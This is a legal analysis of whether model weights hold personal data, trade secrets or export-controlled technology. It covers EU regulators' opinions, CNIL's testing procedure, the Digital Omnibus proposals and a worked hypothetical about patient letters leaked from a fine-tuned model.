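Better interpretability tools could change what it means to hold a weights file in areas of law beyond copyright. Data protection law protects people whose details a model has memorized. Trade-secret law protects confidential business information, and export control limits which technology people can send abroad.

### Whether weights contain personal data

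The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, a company generally needs a legal basis to store, share or run them, and the people concerned can ask the company to delete their data.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. It gave three reasons:

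1. A model handles the name "Mia Müller" as tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Its weights record how tokens relate to each other, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a pattern in the language and not a fact about Mia Müller.
2. The EU's highest court has treated things like IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Each of these points to a particular person or to something they own, whereas tokens and weights do not.
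3. The law counts only lawful ways of identifying someone that don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise and money, and checking the results requires the original training data. Getting past a developer's protections may also be illegal in Germany.

The first argument proves too much, since a string of letters can identify someone even though no single letter does. Enough relationships between tokens can determine a whole passage, which is how Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of a *Harry Potter* novel. The third argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. Someone with open weights has no filters to get past, and an AI agent can supply much of the expertise. Checking the results is still difficult, because a name and a diagnosis in a model's output may be invented.

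In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national authorities, took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. It reasoned that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in coded form. It also counts inaccurate information about a person as personal data, so the law may still cover a false diagnosis.

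Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if anyone in the training data is very unlikely to have their data extracted directly from the model or revealed in its answers, on purpose or by accident. An anonymous model falls outside the GDPR. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or others, including people who were never supposed to have the model file, are reasonably likely to use. According to a footnote, extraction includes deducing data from the model itself with little or no querying, a description that fits interpretability tools well.

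Because the test applies to every person, a low average rate of memorization is not enough to keep a model outside the GDPR. If someone could extract even one patient's unusual record, the regulation covers the whole model.

The two positions have very different consequences:

| Situation | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| A company stores a model on its server | Data protection law does not apply to the storage | The GDPR applies unless the model is anonymous |
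| A person wants their data erased from the model | They can make requests only about inputs and outputs | An authority can order erasure, in some cases of the whole model |
| A company uses a model that someone else trained unlawfully | The use can still be lawful | The company should have checked the model's origin, and its own use may be unlawful |
| Extraction tools improve | The weights still contain no personal data | An anonymous model can stop being anonymous |

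Neither document is a court judgment, but other regulators have since sided with the EDPB on the main point. Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The French authority, CNIL (2025), accepts that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they memorize some of it.

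### How better tools change a file's status

Suppose that in 2026 it would take specialists six months and €50,000 to recover one patient's letter from a published model. If the letter is worth little to anyone else, nobody is reasonably likely to try. If an AI agent can recover it for €20 in 2028, the same file then contains personal data under the EDPB's test.

The functional test for copyright has the same effect, but data protection law puts more pressure on developers to look ahead. The factors in the EDPB's opinion include technological developments as well as the technology available at the time. In 2007, the EDPB's predecessor advised that an organisation planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether someone might identify the people in it in the ninth year. Developers who publish weights can't set such a time limit, because others can keep copies indefinitely.

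Testing gives limited protection because it shows only that a model withstands known attacks. The EDPB also accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than a public one. That makes sense while the weights stay inside the company, but a thief could use any publicly available tool on them.

In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which an EU agency had sent a consultancy comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with their names replaced by codes. The court held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because some holders may have no realistic way to identify the people. If courts applied this reasoning to weights, the same file could be personal data for a laboratory with a new extraction tool but not for a clinic without access to one.

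### The French regulator's procedure

The French authority, CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Developers first look for warning signs, such as names, rare cases or duplicates in the training data, many parameters relative to the data, and fine-tuning on personal data. Most models trained on personal data then need attack tests, which start with simple prompts and become more difficult.

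In one CNIL example, a network recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes than about others. An attacker could use this difference to work out which homes took part, even though the network never outputs text.

A developer whose model fails the test can still put it inside a system that prevents extraction, for example by limiting access and filtering outputs. Using that system may fall outside the GDPR. Users must have no direct access to the model, so this option isn't available for open weights.

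CNIL also recommends that developers recheck their analysis regularly, because improved extraction techniques may show that it was wrong. If someone extracts personal data, the developer must try to stop further extraction and find out whether anyone has exploited the weakness. If a data breach puts people at risk, the developer must notify CNIL within 72 hours. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. CNIL can order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

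The developer may escape liability if its original analysis was sufficient and well documented, the change in technology was unforeseeable, and it responds properly. This rule is reasonable when the change is a surprise. But extraction methods have improved for years, so a developer who publishes weights today can hardly call further improvement unforeseeable. It has a stronger argument if the new method works in a way nobody had anticipated.

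### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under one amendment, information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person it was about, even if a later recipient could. A developer without a good extraction tool might then have been free to publish a model even if people who downloaded it could recover names from it.

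According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement of February 2026, the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly urged lawmakers to reject this change, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states decided to keep the existing definition, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreement on 21 October 2026. Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expects in February. Until the institutions agree, the existing GDPR applies.

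A second amendment concerns sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a model by accident. The Commission proposed requiring developers to remove such data when they find it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, they could instead prevent the data from affecting outputs or reaching other people. The Council of European Dentists (CED) reproduces the wording in *Digital Omnibus on GDPR* (2026) and asks how anyone could know that a particular piece of health data had not influenced an output. The EDPB supports the aim of this exception but wants a clearer scope and safeguards throughout a model's life.

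Better interpretability could help with the dentists' objection by showing whether a memorized record affects a given answer. It could also make removal easier, giving developers less excuse to leave the data in place. But the alternative to removal makes little sense for an open-weight model, because other people already have the weights.

### Trade secrets in public and stolen weights

US federal law and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, set similar conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Information is not secret if people in the field generally know it or can easily find it out.

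Both laws generally allow reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works or was made. US law excludes it from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. The directive lets people observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public, or one they lawfully possess if they have no valid legal duty to limit their acquisition of the secret.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training recipe. A competitor who works out the recipe from the weights has probably acquired it lawfully and can use it. Present methods give only rough estimates of a training mixture, so the recipe may still be a trade secret after publication, in which case a rival who bribed an employee to reveal it would be liable. Once anyone can easily recover the recipe from the weights with a common tool, the protection ends. Even before then, a court might ask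 whether a developer who published the weights had taken reasonable steps to protect the recipe.

Client data is different because the developer may have had no right to publish it. Suppose a consultancy fine-tunes a model on its clients' confidential price lists and releases the weights. The clients could sue the consultancy for disclosing their secrets. Someone who extracts a price list from the weights can't safely rely on the right to reverse engineer, because both laws also apply to anyone who knows, or should know, that a secret reached them through a breach of duty. A researcher who finds the list by chance might be innocent at first but could be liable if they use it after a client explains where it came from.

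A developer could add a licence term that forbids analysis of the weights. Under the directive's preamble, contracts can rule out reverse engineering, but other laws may limit such contracts. For example, a licence can't remove the right that EU software law gives lawful users to study how a program works, though it is unclear whether weights count as a program.

In the United States, a federal appeals court enforced a licence term against reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). But breaking a contract and stealing a trade secret are separate wrongs. In a case about DVD encryption the same year, a judge of California's supreme court doubted that a standard consumer licence could make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A licence also binds only those who accept it, and someone who gets a copy of an open-weight model from a third party may never have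 accepted its licence. I therefore expect such terms to deter companies more than they protect secrets.

The exception for reverse engineering doesn't protect a thief, because it requires lawful access to the product. Closed weights can be trade secrets, so a thief who extracts a training recipe from them is exploiting the original theft. A buyer is also liable if they knew or should have known that the weights were stolen. EU law also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, which might include a new model trained with that recipe.

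However, waiting could help the thief. Under US federal trade secret law, the owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. Continuing misuse counts as a single claim, so a company that discovers a theft in 2026 and does not sue might have no federal civil claim left if the thief learns to read the weights in 2031.

### Export control

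In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Besides restricting chips, it added the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to the list of controlled technology. It exempted published weights. Exporters of other weights would have needed a licence, with exceptions for some companies based in allied countries.

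A common estimate for the operations used in training is

C ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, C is about 7.2 × 10²³, or roughly 1/140 of the threshold. Only a developer with very large computing resources could have reached the threshold.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. Unless a new rule lists weights again, closed weights fall under the general export rules. These restrict dealings with embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations, and exports for certain military uses or for weapons of mass destruction. The department also warned that helping to train a model for such uses could require a licence.

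The January rule would probably not have covered a feature dictionary made from a listed model. The rule defined weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs, and the model gives the same outputs with or without the dictionary. A description in English contains no parameters. One layer copied from the model would have been a harder case, because its numbers help determine the outputs.

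This leaves an odd gap, because a description of what the model has learned could be more useful to a foreign competitor than weights it lacks the computing power to run. But US rules also control technology by subject, so exporting a description that explained how to produce a controlled pathogen or a missile part could require a licence even if exporting the weights did not.

Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. If a foreign researcher examines a model that has memorized such technology, whether an export takes place may depend on what the researcher's tools reveal. Published information is generally exempt, but it is unclear whether technology counts as published if it is in a public file that nobody can yet read.

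### A model trained on patient letters

Suppose a French company that supplies software to hospitals fine-tunes a public model with 8 billion weights on 200,000 patient letters. Before training, it runs a program to replace the names with codes, but the program misses the names in 200 letters. The company prompts the model for names, gets none that appear in the letters, and publishes the weights. Two years later, researchers release a tool that compares the model with its public base and recovers 30 patients' names and diagnoses.

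On Hamburg's view, storing and sharing the weights would remain outside the GDPR, although the company needed a legal basis to train on the letters and anyone who prints the names is handling personal data. On the EDPB's view, the weights contain personal data at least from when the tool makes extraction realistic, and perhaps from the start if the company should have expected such a tool.

CNIL discusses a similar case, in which a hospital fine-tunes a model on coded medical reports and finds that simple prompts recover data from the public pretraining text. The hospital must either assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract or test stronger attacks. The company in this example had tried only prompts, so it should have continued testing. Tools for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base already existed, so the company would struggle to argue that the new tool was unforeseeable.

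The company now has to take the model down, investigate the breach and notify CNIL. Since diagnoses are sensitive, it probably has to tell the patients too. Hospitals that downloaded the model need to decide whether they can lawfully keep using it. CNIL could order the company to withdraw or retrain the model, but the company may not know who has copies. The Commission's proposed exception for sensitive data would not help, because it covers data the training did not need, and the company trained the model on these letters for their medical content.

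Trade-secret law does not help the patients, because a diagnosis is private but not usually a commercial secret. The hospital might have a claim against the company if the letters also revealed something like an unpublished treatment programme that gave the hospital an advantage over competitors. The researchers who built the tool would probably not be liable if they published the method and left out what they had recovered.

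Export control would hardly matter, because the model was published, its training used far too little computing power to meet even the withdrawn US threshold, and patients' names are not controlled technology. An American company that trained a model on letters about more than 10,000 American patients could face restrictions, however. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted commercial deals that give China, Russia and four other countries access to health data on that scale, even if the data is coded or anonymized. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. A free public download might not count as such a deal, but selling the model to a Chinese hospital group could.
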